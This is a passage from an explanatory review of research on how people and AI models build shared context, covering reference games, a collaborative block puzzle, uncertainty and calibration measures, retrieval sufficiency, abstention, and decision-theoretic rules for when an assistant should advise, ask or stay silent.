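The AI pairs and the mixed pairs began with almost the same accuracy, well above the 10 per cent expected from blind guessing, but benefited by very different amounts from the same kind of feedback. The minimum shared context is therefore hard to define by how often partners understand each other at the outset, because pairs that start level can still differ in whether they can use a correction. The mixed pairs did improve, so the feedback was probably of some use to them, although some of the gain may have come from practice.

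Jones and colleagues used another AI model to sort the descriptions and found that 68 per cent of those in human pairs were analogies alone, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5 per cent in AI pairs. Most of the other descriptions in AI pairs listed triangles and diamonds, with or without an analogy. Human pairs shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while AI pairs went from 58 to 56. When the AI described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to keep wording that had worked than wording that had failed.

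### Why humanlike messages didn't fix accuracy

Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the AI's long-winded, unhelpful style explained the first result. They used a new prompt to instruct GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and make them shorter as the game went on. For example, a description that began as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of body parts would end as just "leaping dancer".

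The new prompt succeeded in making the AI's style more human. Messages in mixed pairs were now as short as those in human pairs, and 59 per cent of people thought their AI partner was human, compared with 12 per cent under the original prompt. Accuracy improved slightly, but both accuracy and reuse stayed far below the levels in human pairs.

A likely reason is that a model can control the length of a message by following an instruction, but whether the message works depends on the reader. A long description gives several clues, so someone who can't see a diamond-shaped head may still recognize the figure by its skinny right leg. A short label like "leaping dancer" works only if both partners see a dancer in the same figure. Two copies of GPT-5 probably see the same things, since they have the same training, and under the new prompt AI pairs were both brief and accurate. Jones and colleagues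 conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see, and that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair and not to either partner alone.

The experiment didn't measure how similarly people and GPT-5 see each figure, so this explanation is an inference. Still, the results count against two simpler explanations. Differences in message length can't explain the gap, because the new prompt removed them. A failure to learn from success can't fully explain it either, because the AI tended to keep wording that had worked under that prompt.

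Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small follow-up. They paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the basket task. These mixed pairs generally did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. When Claude was the matcher, accuracy was only 8 per cent in the last round. But they ran each combination at most twice.

The 59 per cent figure may be the most worrying result for ordinary users. The prompt made the AI harder to recognise but left most of the misunderstanding in place, and people who think their partner is human have less reason to explain things fully.

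### Reasoning effort and newer models

The two experiments had conflicting results for AI pairs, whose accuracy fell with baskets and rose to near-perfect with tangrams. Members of both teams investigated this together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, June 2026). They ran 40 sessions of the basket task with pairs of GPT-5.2 or pairs of the newer GPT-5.5. Half the sessions used a prompt in the style of the basket study, with instructions to be concise but informative. The other half used one in the style of the second tangram experiment, with instructions such as "SERIOUSLY-in later rounds just 1-2 words".

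Both models stayed wordy with the gentler prompt, with GPT-5.2 pairs averaging 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs 710. The blunt prompt cut these averages by 63 and 76 per cent respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 was describing each basket in about three words, all carried over from the round before, with 97.5 per cent accuracy. On every measure listed above, this looks like two partners with a lot of common ground. But this pattern appeared only when the instructions asked for it, whereas people shorten their descriptions without being told.

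The result is discouraging if the measures are meant to test whether AI models work out for themselves what a partner no longer needs to hear. It matters less if the goal is just short, accurate messages between two copies of a model, because a more direct prompt can produce them.

Accuracy stayed high under both prompts, without the decline seen in the original basket study. This time the models could see the pictures from earlier rounds, marked to show which placements had been right. That is probably an important part of the explanation, but the June study also changed other details of the software, so it doesn't isolate the cause. It does suggest that giving a model a better record of what has happened can remove some of what looks like a lack of common ground.

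The low reasoning settings are another reason for caution. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Zeng and colleagues switched it off in the main basket study because people in a conversation don't like to wait, and Jones and colleagues set it to low. In follow-up runs with AI pairs at low, medium and high effort, accuracy in the fourth round was between 92 and 100 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the main study. Each setting had only one or two sessions, and with 12 baskets a single mistake lowers accuracy by 8 points, so the runs can't establish a trend.

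Earlier models had similar trouble. According to *TRACE* (2026), a September paper on the same kind of task, Zhao and Conwell tested five models in 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds of tangrams, but pairs of AI agents formed no comparable conventions.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the June study had no human partners. The finding that AI directors' accuracy falls may already be out of date. The gap between mixed pairs and human pairs seems more reliable because it persisted when the prompt changed, but it was also measured in models given little or no time to reason.

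### An invented language that did work

People and the language model Llama 3 70B settled on shared words. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, gave players 27 pictures that differed in shape, colour and number, such as two green shapes or three blue ones. Players first studied made-up words like "watopo" for 15 of the pictures. Then they took turns naming a picture for their partner to pick out of four. Fifteen people each played with the model. The experimenters told them their partner was human, and nine believed it. Another 15 pairs consisted of two people.

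The people who played with the model succeeded 66 per cent of the time and tended to improve from round to round. Human pairs rose from 52 to 80 per cent over the four rounds. The vocabularies that people and the model developed together also looked more like those of human pairs than those of two models. The scores in the two studies are not so different, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues present their result as a success and Jones and colleagues describe their mixed pairs as failing. Picking one picture from four at random succeeds 25 per cent of the time, so 66 per cent is about 55 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect score. The 70 per cent in the tangram game, which had ten figures to choose from, is about 67 per cent of the way.

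The tasks differ in at least three ways that would help a mixed pair form a vocabulary:

- The model never had to interpret a picture. It received each one as a line of text that stated the shape, the colour and the number, so the partners couldn't disagree about what there was to describe.
- Both partners began with the same 15 words, though people remembered them badly and could freely label only about a tenth of the pictures correctly before the game.
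- The software kept a word list for the model, replaced old words with newly generated ones and marked whether the last exchange about a picture had succeeded. Some of the model's flexibility therefore came from the software around it.

If the trouble with tangrams is that people and models see different things in them, the text descriptions removed that obstacle. An assistant working on a spreadsheet or a form, where the fields have names, may be closer to the game with text descriptions than to the one with tangrams. But a person who asks about a noise in the car, or paint that has "gone thick", is asking the assistant to interpret something nobody has labelled.

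The same experiment also shows how accuracy can hide ambiguity. Two copies of the model communicated reliably even though they used the same word for several pictures. On average, only 62 per cent of their labels were unique, compared with 84 per cent for people. The repeated words caused no confusion when the four pictures on offer didn't include two with the same name.

### A puzzle in which each partner sees half

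The matching tasks above compare different kinds of partner. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, February 2026) introduced a puzzle benchmark that also varies how much of the situation the partners can both see. GPT-4.1 played the puzzle with 40 people, and a later study of uncertainty uses the same puzzle.

One partner, the Helper, sees a target design made of four patterned blocks. The other, the Worker, has to build it from a set of 24 pieces, many of them similar. The Worker can't see the target, and the Helper can't see the pieces. In half the games, the Helper also gets a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sends a message. In the other half, they communicate only in words. After a practice round, each pair solves four puzzles that reuse the same pieces in new arrangements. The AI plays the Helper with half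 the people and the Worker with the rest.

The benchmark measures three levels: the task, the objects and the conversation. At the task level, it records whether the finished pattern is exactly right and how many words and turns the pair needed. At the object level, it records which phrases each partner uses for a piece and which ones they share. At the conversation level, it sorts messages into presentations, requests for clarification, repairs and acceptances. The conversation level is the most useful addition, since it can show whether partners use fewer words because they understand each other or because they have stopped trying.

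Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, but they did not improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition. The partners had few phrases in common, and the number shrank over time. Some people did begin to copy the AI's use of the software's identification numbers for the pieces, writing instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". This was a convention of sorts, although people did most of the adapting and had to remember or look up the numbers.

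In older experiments with two people, partners who couldn't see each other's work talked more to make up for it. Poelitz and colleagues found no such increase. Without the view of the board, pairs asked for clarification and made repairs less often, even though they needed to more. In the chat logs, one person who had placed a piece asked "is that right?", and the AI replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. Corrections were also sometimes lost between puzzles. A person told the AI to rotate a piece by 90 degrees after placing it, and had to repeat this when the same piece came up in the next puzzle. People may well have stopped asking because it didn't help, and anyone who only counted questions would have mistaken the drop for progress.

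Seeing the board helped even though the partners never developed much of a common vocabulary. For this task, it seems to have made up for some of what their words left unclear. The study is limited evidence for a general rule because it had only ten people in each combination of role and view, used a model that was already old when the study appeared, and scored a pattern with one wrong piece as a complete failure. It also compared only two levels of shared context, too few to reveal a threshold.

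## Detecting that too little is shared and showing it to the person

An assistant that lacks a fact can still help if it notices the gap and makes it visible. In principle this takes four steps:

1. List the things the person might mean.
2. Estimate how probable each one is.
3. Check whether the probability sits on one of them or is spread over several.
4. Tell the person, in a form they can compare with what they meant.

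Someone whose paint has gone thick might have a water-based paint, an oil-based one or something rarer, such as a two-part epoxy. Suppose the assistant gives these 70, 25 and 5 per cent. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each candidate and ln is the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability. For the paint it is 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.15, or 0.75 nats. Two equally likely candidates would give 0.69 nats, so the assistant is about as unsure as it would be about a coin toss.

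*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) automates the first three steps. Its system prompts a language model for clarified versions of a question, merges those that mean the same, optionally estimates how likely each remaining reading is, and computes the entropy. For "When did *The Office* end?", the readings include the American and British series. Without merging, five rewordings of one reading would count as five readings. The likelihoods matter for a question like "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which could be about Canadian or Australian money but is probably about American money.

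Earlier methods had the model answer each version of a question and then compared the answers. Nahum and colleagues argue that this comparison can mislead. A model that knows little about British television may give one date for both versions, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same question differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Sometimes two readings do have the same answer for now. The tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, and the choice of measure matters only when the person asks a follow-up.

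### Knowing how often and knowing when

A confidence estimate can fail in two separate ways. Calibration concerns whether the probabilities match the results, so that about 70 per cent of the answers with 70 per cent confidence are right. Discrimination concerns whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives five answers:

| Answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
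| A | 90% | right |
| B | 80% | right |
| C | 70% | wrong |
| D | 60% | right |
| E | 50% | wrong |

An assistant with an average confidence of 70 per cent and an accuracy of 60 per cent is overconfident by 10 points. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

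The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Here that is true of five of the six pairs, all except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Taking 10 points off every confidence would correct the average and leave the AUROC at 0.83. Giving all five answers a confidence of 60 per cent would also correct the average, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5, because a tie counts as half a win. The person could then tell how often the assistant is wrong, but not which answers are more likely to be wrong.

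The hard part is detecting when too little context has been shared. On three benchmarks, the method of Nahum and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.63 at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, compared with 0.61 for the best method that compares answers. Neither score is high, though Nahum and colleagues' method generated 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

One obstacle is that a single confidence score mixes up different reasons for being unsure. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates three of them, which call for different responses:

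- The model doesn't know the answer. It should look the answer up or decline.
- The question has several right answers, such as a request to name a desert animal. Any one will do.
- The question is missing something. The model should ask.

The dataset has 539 questions, each in three versions that match these cases. Across five models and 16 methods of estimating uncertainty, ambiguous questions lowered the estimates when they should have raised them. A model that settles on one reading of a question can be very sure of its answer to that reading. The assistant in the paint story, for example, presumably had no doubts about how to thin water-based paint. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise concludes that uncertainty scores don't distinguish ambiguity from ignorance, even in combination, and reports that a separate ambiguity detector made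 errors easier to predict.

### How well models recognise their own misunderstandings

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the problem from the model's uncertainty through to the person's decision. They reused recorded games from their block puzzle, in which a human Helper describes a piece and an AI Worker has to find it among 24. They used only games in which the Helper couldn't see the board, and annotated by hand which piece each Helper had meant.

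GPT-4.1 had placed the right piece on 53 per cent of the 554 turns they scored. They measured its confidence in those placements in three ways. The simplest was to read the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token (a short unit of text) when it wrote the piece's number. They also rescaled these probabilities with a correction fitted on separate data. Finally, in a separate request, they gave the model the same information and asked it to state a probability for each of the 24 pieces.

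| Source of confidence | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Rescaled token probabilities | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Stated beliefs | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Just asking the model removed nearly all the overconfidence. It barely improved how well confidence separated right placements from wrong ones, and the differences in AUROC are small enough that they could be due to chance. An AUROC of 0.65 means that a right placement gets more confidence than a wrong one about two times in three.

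To vary the source of the difficulty, Poelitz and colleagues next replayed recorded turns to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, changing one thing at a time. One test made the instruction steadily vaguer, from a full description with the piece's number down to "Place the next piece." The error rate rose from 0 to 77 per cent, and the entropy of the models' stated beliefs rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, equivalent to going from about 4 equally likely pieces to 16. The models also placed pieces less often. With each step, the share of turns on which they placed anything fell by about 23 or 24 percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and by 9 for GPT-4.1.

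The starting entropy is oddly high. Even when the instruction included the piece's number and the models made no errors, the stated beliefs were as spread out as if four candidates were equally likely. Changes in entropy are therefore more informative than its level.

In the other test the instruction stayed the same and the pieces changed. One board had no pieces resembling the target, and another had five look-alikes. Errors rose from 19 to 50 per cent, but entropy barely changed. The models often moved their highest probability to a look-alike, nearly as high as before, rather than spreading it over the similar pieces. With pictures, the most probable piece differed between the two boards on 38 per cent of turns. In 79 per cent of these cases the new piece was a look-alike, compared with about 15 per cent expected by chance.

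So the models detected vague wording far better than ambiguity in the situation. They might therefore miss the ambiguity in the message from the woman with the enamel. "My paint has gone thick" is a clear sentence, but it could describe very different tins of paint.

Models also seldom expressed their uncertainty. With pictures, clarification questions appeared on 3.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's turns, 16.7 per cent of GPT-5's and 6.2 per cent of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5's questions were reasonably well placed. They appeared on 22 per cent of the turns where the recorded Worker had chosen wrongly and 11 per cent of those where it had chosen rightly. When text descriptions replaced the pictures, GPT-5's questions were more frequent, but their rate no longer differed clearly between wrong and right choices. GPT-5.5 needed clarification somewhat less because it was more accurate, but a third of its placements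 were still wrong. These were replays of single turns, so they can't show how the questions would have affected the rest of the game.

Poelitz and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a model added an explicit statement of uncertainty whenever its entropy was above the median. Depending on the model and on whether it saw pictures or text, this rule would flag 57 to 68 per cent of the wrong placements, but also 41 to 48 per cent of the right ones.

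### What people do with a description or a hedge

For the human half of the study, 210 people in the United Kingdom read recorded conversations from the Helper's side. After a message from the Worker, they rated how likely it was that the Worker had the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, have it changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The turns came from the first two puzzles of each game, where the Worker was right only about 36 per cent of the time. Each person saw one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people per version:

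| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description plus hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% |
| Description plus hedges from the model's own entropy | 60% | 50% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The Worker often just repeated the Helper's own words, and it sounded confident, with an average rating of 86 out of 100.

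The description added about five words and cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without reducing acceptance of right ones. It did not make the Worker sound less confident. The Helper knows which piece they meant, so they can compare it with a precise description of the piece on the board. Seeing their partner's guess helped signallers in the word game in the same way.

Hedges on known errors brought people's decisions close to those of people who could see the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, which no assistant can do. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The result shows that people respond sensibly to well-placed doubt, but not how an assistant would know when to express it.

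The version that used the model's own entropy is the realistic one, and it worked badly. The software added a hedge whenever entropy exceeded 1.34 nats, a threshold that made hedges about as frequent as errors. Of the 42 turns it flagged, 29 (69 per cent) were wrong, hardly better than the rate of about 64 per cent across all turns. People accepted right moves that carried a hedge 49 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the same moves with the description alone. They accepted wrong moves that had no hedge slightly more often than with the description alone, at 62 against 56 per cent. They may have read the missing hedge as reassurance, though a difference this small could easily be chance.

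Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The results lean in that direction, but none of the differences in acceptance between this version and the plain description were statistically significant. The study was also a hard test of self-hedging. On the turns used in the human study, the model's stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, so the hedges conveyed very little information. An assistant with better discrimination might do better.

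The harm done by misplaced hedges also depends on how often the assistant is right. A decision counts as good here if the person accepts a right move or doesn't accept a wrong one. At the Worker's accuracy of 36.4 per cent, the original messages led to about 43 per cent good decisions, the descriptions to 56 per cent and the self-placed hedges to 54 per cent. If the Worker had been right 80 per cent of the time and people had reacted in the same way, the figures would be about 68, 71 and 58 per cent, so a fairly reliable assistant that hedged this poorly would do better not to hedge.

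In all of these results, participants were judging recorded turns, so their choices didn't affect the game and their requests for an explanation were never answered. In a live exchange, a question would get an answer, and people might learn over time how much weight to give a particular assistant's hedges.

A list of possible interpretations shows the person what may be wrong with an answer, which a hedge leaves out. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a prompt that makes a model list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. In the paint example, the answers would be water if the paint is water-based and white spirit if it is oil-based. The model doesn't need information about which applies, but it does have to generate both interpretations.

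### When the supplied material falls short

Sometimes the assistant lacks a fact about the world rather than an understanding of what the person means. Many assistants search a collection of documents and answer from the passages they find, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Even with these passages, the assistant may not have enough information to answer.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can run it before replying. The test is stricter than relevance. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is named after. A passage on what the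 error means and what can cause it is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question. The test also covers ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it is enough if the text adds that he took a train from there to Marseille.

A model can apply the test fairly well. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the answer is present seems easier than noticing that a puzzle piece has a twin, probably because the model can compare the question with the passages.

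Models are nevertheless more likely to answer when they are given documents. In the experiments by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6 per cent with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent without them and 52 per cent with them. Much of this change is appropriate, since Gemini's figures come from questions about changing facts, and the supplied material was sufficient for 77 per cent of those. Rashtchian and Juan highlight a more worrying result, in which Google's smaller Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2 per cent of questions with no context and 66.1 per cent with insufficient context. But the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search didn't find enough, and these may well be harder.

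*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. It tests whether small open models can tell which disease a drug is used for, with and without a page of text. The models chose from five diseases and "not enough information to tell". Some pages named only the wider family of the disease. For lovastatin, for example, the answer is familial hyperlipidaemia, but the page mentions only hyperlipidaemia. Other pages discussed the drug but named neither the disease nor its family.

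Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters declined to answer 28.5 percentage points more often when given an uninformative page than when given no page. With a partial page, the increase was only 14.7 points. The models therefore answered 13.8 points more often with a partial page than with an uninformative one, and 7.7 of those points were wrong answers and 6.1 were right ones.

Whether partial context is worse than none therefore depends on whether "none" means an uninformative page or no page. Partial pages led to more wrong answers than uninformative pages did, but they made the models more cautious about diseases than having no page did. In a second set of questions, about which species eat, pollinate or live on which others, the models were about as likely to answer with a partial page as with no page. When they answered from a partial page, they were right 22 to 28 per cent of the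 time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five options.

To check the cause, Rayeed and colleagues edited pages that named the exact disease. Replacing the disease's name with the name of its family reduced refusals by 17.4 points compared with deleting the sentence. Wrong answers accounted for only 5.1 of those points, so a partial clue can also help. The effect was strongest for families with 20 or fewer members, where the edited page comes closest to giving the answer.

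The obvious remedies did not work well. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on partial pages (AUROC 0.59 to 0.72) than on pages with the exact name (0.73 to 0.87). A model with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate than one with 7 billion when answering from partial pages. Telling the models to decline when a page named only a broad category made them decline more often on every kind of page, including pages that contained the answer. Much larger models may behave differently. The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem, because it does not allow a true but incomplete answer such as "hyperlipidaemia". When the options were removed, 17.5 to 45 per cent of answers to partial pages were of this kind.

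Background from the person can have a similar effect. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which each question opens with a short scenario about a player, ten models correctly declined 57.4 per cent of unanswerable questions without the scenario and 50.9 per cent with it. Extra context may not include what the assistant needs. A paragraph about the nursery she is painting would not have told the assistant what was in the tin.

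An assistant that declined whenever the material was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly, from what they already knew, by piecing fragments together or by luck. Combining the sufficiency test with the model's own confidence worked better. For several models, it raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 per cent.

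A product that Google announced in June 2026 goes further by identifying which information is missing. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies. A checking step compares the request with the results, reports that allergy information is missing and starts a new search for words like "rashes". Google reports that the system correctly answered 90.1 per cent of 824 multi-step questions while choosing among four document collections.

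### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model can detect that information is missing and still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the intermediate reasoning of two open models on questions that lacked a necessary premise, including mathematical and medical ones. The models recognised the problem in 45 and 53 per cent of cases but declined to answer in only 19 and 21 per cent. When they recognised the problem but did not decline, they typically filled the gap with an assumption and gave a definite answer.

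This gap is easier to close than the gap in detection. Prompting the two models to check first for missing information raised the rates at which they declined to answer to 53 and 66 per cent. Training them to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it raised the rates to 89 and 72 per cent. After this training, nearly every detected problem led to a refusal, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 92 to 87 per cent for one model and from 98 to 93 per cent for the other.

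When an assistant notices in conversation that it lacks context, it is often better to answer and state its assumption than to refuse. "I can't say without knowing the type of paint" and "this assumes water-based paint" both show the person what information is missing, but the second comes with an answer they may be able to use.

### What only the person can reveal

Of the shortfalls above, a system has the best chance of detecting these by itself:

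- vague wording
- several readings, if the model knows them all
- something the question asks for that the supplied material doesn't contain

A model is worse at detecting that it has too little context when a clear description fits several things, or when the material comes close to an answer without reaching it. In both cases, one candidate seems plausible and the model becomes confident in it.

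Some gaps in shared context don't show up in the model's uncertainty. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats ambiguity as depending on the model as well as the question. A question about *The Jungle Book* has at least two readings for a model with information about both films, and one for a model with information about only one of them. Larger models tended to find more of the valid answers. But a reading that a model can't generate gets no probability, so the model's entropy can be zero even when its reading is completely wrong.

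Even a model with encyclopaedic knowledge lacks facts about a person's own situation. If someone asks for advice on painting her kitchen, the model can recognise that the type of paint matters and that she hasn't mentioned it. But general knowledge won't reveal that she already thinned the paint this morning, that she wants it thick to fill a crack, or that the tin holds something other than what the label says. She could tell the model the first two if she had a reason to, but she wouldn't know about the third herself.

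No threshold on uncertainty will catch these, because there may be no uncertainty to measure. Describing the interpretation every time doesn't require detecting anything, which is probably why the plain description did so well in the puzzle. But the person has to be able to spot the mismatch. The Helpers knew which piece they had meant, and the woman knows she bought an enamel. Someone who had found the tin in a shed would have to read the label first to know.

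## Deciding whether to speak, ask or stay silent

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the woman's thickened paint is water-based. It could tell her to stir in water, ask what kind of paint she has, or give no advice. The best choice depends on how much the right advice would help her, how much harm the wrong advice would do, and how likely she is to notice that it's wrong.

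### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance that the advice fits her situation. If she follows it, she gains G when it fits and loses L when it doesn't. Let a be the rate at which people accept advice that fits, and q the rate at which they accept advice that doesn't. Ignored advice and silence both have a value of zero.

Speaking then makes a difference in only two cases. With probability pa she gets good advice and uses it, and with probability (1 − p)q she gets bad advice and uses it. On average, speaking is worth

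paG − (1 − p)qL.

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = qL/(aG + qL).

Above p*, speaking is better than silence. Below it, speaking does harm on average. The same condition is easier to read as odds:

p*/(1 − p*) = (L/G) × (q/a).

The first factor is the stakes. The second is how badly people tell good advice from bad. If people accept good and bad advice equally often, the second factor equals 1 and the acceptance rates don't affect the result.

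Suppose she gains 10 points if the tin is rescued and loses 30 if it is ruined. These payoffs are invented, but Poelitz and colleagues measured the acceptance rates below in their block puzzle.

| Message | a | q | p* | Worth at p = 0.7 | Worth at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.79 | 0.783 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 4.8 |
| With a plain description | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| With well-placed hedges | 0.737 | 0.364 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
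| With self-placed hedges | 0.601 | 0.502 | 0.71 | −0.3 | 3.9 |

People accepted right and wrong default messages at almost the same rate, so the break-even point is the same as if they followed every instruction. At 70 per cent, the assistant is below that point and should not give the advice about water. If it also describes its assumptions, the same advice is just about worth giving, even though the assistant has no more information about the tin.

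A message with a lower break-even can still be worth less. Hedges the model placed using its own uncertainty lower p* to 0.71, but they also make people reject a lot of good advice. Once p is above about 0.82, the default message is worth more than the self-hedged one.

The stakes matter more than any of this. If she first tests the water on a spoonful of paint in a jar lid, a mistake might lose her 1 point instead of 30. With the default acceptance rates, p* drops to 0.09, and advice at p = 0.7 is worth 5.3 points. If the paint were for a client's staircase and a mistake lost her 300 points, p* would be 0.97. An assistant that is 70 per cent sure therefore understands her well enough to advise her when she tests the paint first, but not nearly well enough to advise her on the client's staircase.

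The formula also suggests that the three readings of a minimum are compatible because they describe different situations. Suppose p rises as the partners share more context. If mistakes are serious and people miss some of them, feedback given with less than the minimum context does harm. If mistakes are harmless, or people catch them all, feedback given too early only wastes time. If the partners share so much context that the person already knows what the assistant would tell her, G shrinks towards zero, so feedback is most useful at an intermediate level of shared context.

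The rule is hard to use because the assistant needs a realistic p. In the block puzzle, GPT-4.1 had 97 per cent confidence but was right 53 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above and default messages, a model that overconfident would estimate that each message gains the person about 7 points, when it would actually lose them about 7.

The assistant also has to guess G and L, because it may not know facts that affect them, such as whether she has a second tin in the garage. G and L are both measured against what would have happened without the advice, so if she was going to pour in water anyway, bad advice to do so does her no extra harm.

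### Thresholds in an email program

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a threshold of this kind in describing LookOut, a Microsoft program that worked inside Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

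Horvitz gives a utility to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants the help. The threshold is the probability that the user wants the help at which acting and not acting have the same expected utility. The formula for p* is the special case in which doing nothing always has zero utility, with G and L scaled by how often people accept.

Keeping all four utilities makes it easier to see how circumstances change the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so the program should act on weaker evidence. It should wait for stronger evidence when the user is concentrating on another task, because they lose more from an unwanted interruption.

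The program can also ask whether the user wants help. Asking is usually worth less than acting when the user wants the help, because it takes an extra step, but it does less damage when they don't. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 10 points if the user wants it and −10 if they don't, while asking is worth 8 and −2. The program should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. If the program couldn't ask, it should act whenever the probability is above 0.5.

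LookOut also made its mistakes less disruptive. If nobody answered its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared after a delay based on how likely the user was to want help. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing a date. Horvitz calls this "doing less". The equivalent for paint is advice to test any thinner in a jar lid first, which is useful whatever the tin contains.

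When an assistant offers help can matter as much as whether it guesses correctly what the person wants. Horvitz recorded how long several users read a message before opening the scheduling tools, and found that this time increased with the message's length, up to a point. He used the result to delay LookOut's offers. He doesn't report whether people got more done with LookOut than without it, so his work is better evidence that a designer can build a rule for when to offer help than that the rule helps users.

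### When a question is worth its cost

The same arithmetic shows how much a question about the paint is worth. Suppose asking it would raise p to 0.9, because the assistant could match its advice to her answer. The other 10 per cent allows for problems such as a misread label. With the default acceptance rates, advice at p = 0.9 is worth 4.8 points.

If p is 0.6 before the question, speaking straight away would lose 4.7 points. Silence is the better alternative, so the question is worth asking if its burden on her is less than 4.8 points. If p is already 0.8, speaking straight away is worth 1.6 points and the question adds only 3.1, so its burden must be less than that. If the burden of a question is 2 points, the assistant should stop asking once p passes about 0.84.

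The drawbacks of a question for her include the time it takes to reply, a walk to the shed to read the label, and irritation if the answer seems obvious. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that asking will change how ready she is to accept advice.

A question is useful only if at least one answer to it would change the advice. For example, the assistant doesn't need to ask whether a door is indoors or outdoors if it would recommend the same thinner for both. Decision theorists call this method value-of-information analysis. For each thing it could find out, the assistant works out the best action under every possible answer, weights the results by how likely the answers are, and compares the total with the expected result of acting now.

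Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, used this analysis in a system called Quartet, which treats grounding as a series of such decisions. Quartet keeps track of four levels at which a conversation can fail:

- the channel, or whether the user is addressing the system at all
- the signal, or whether it has picked up the right words
- the intention, or whether it has grasped what the user wants
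- the conversation, or whether the two are engaged in the same activity

These are close to the four states Barbara could have been in when Alan asked about the car. Quartet estimates the probability of failure at each level and chooses the response with the highest expected utility.

One program built on Quartet acted as a receptionist at Microsoft's offices. In a sample exchange, a visitor asks whether he has to call a friend upstairs himself. The speech recogniser garbles the sentence, and the program gives the most likely goal, asking for directions, a probability of only about one half. It apologises that it may not have heard properly and asks him to repeat the request, so the visitor knows what went wrong. A bare "I don't understand" might have led him to rephrase the request in words that the recogniser would also have garbled.

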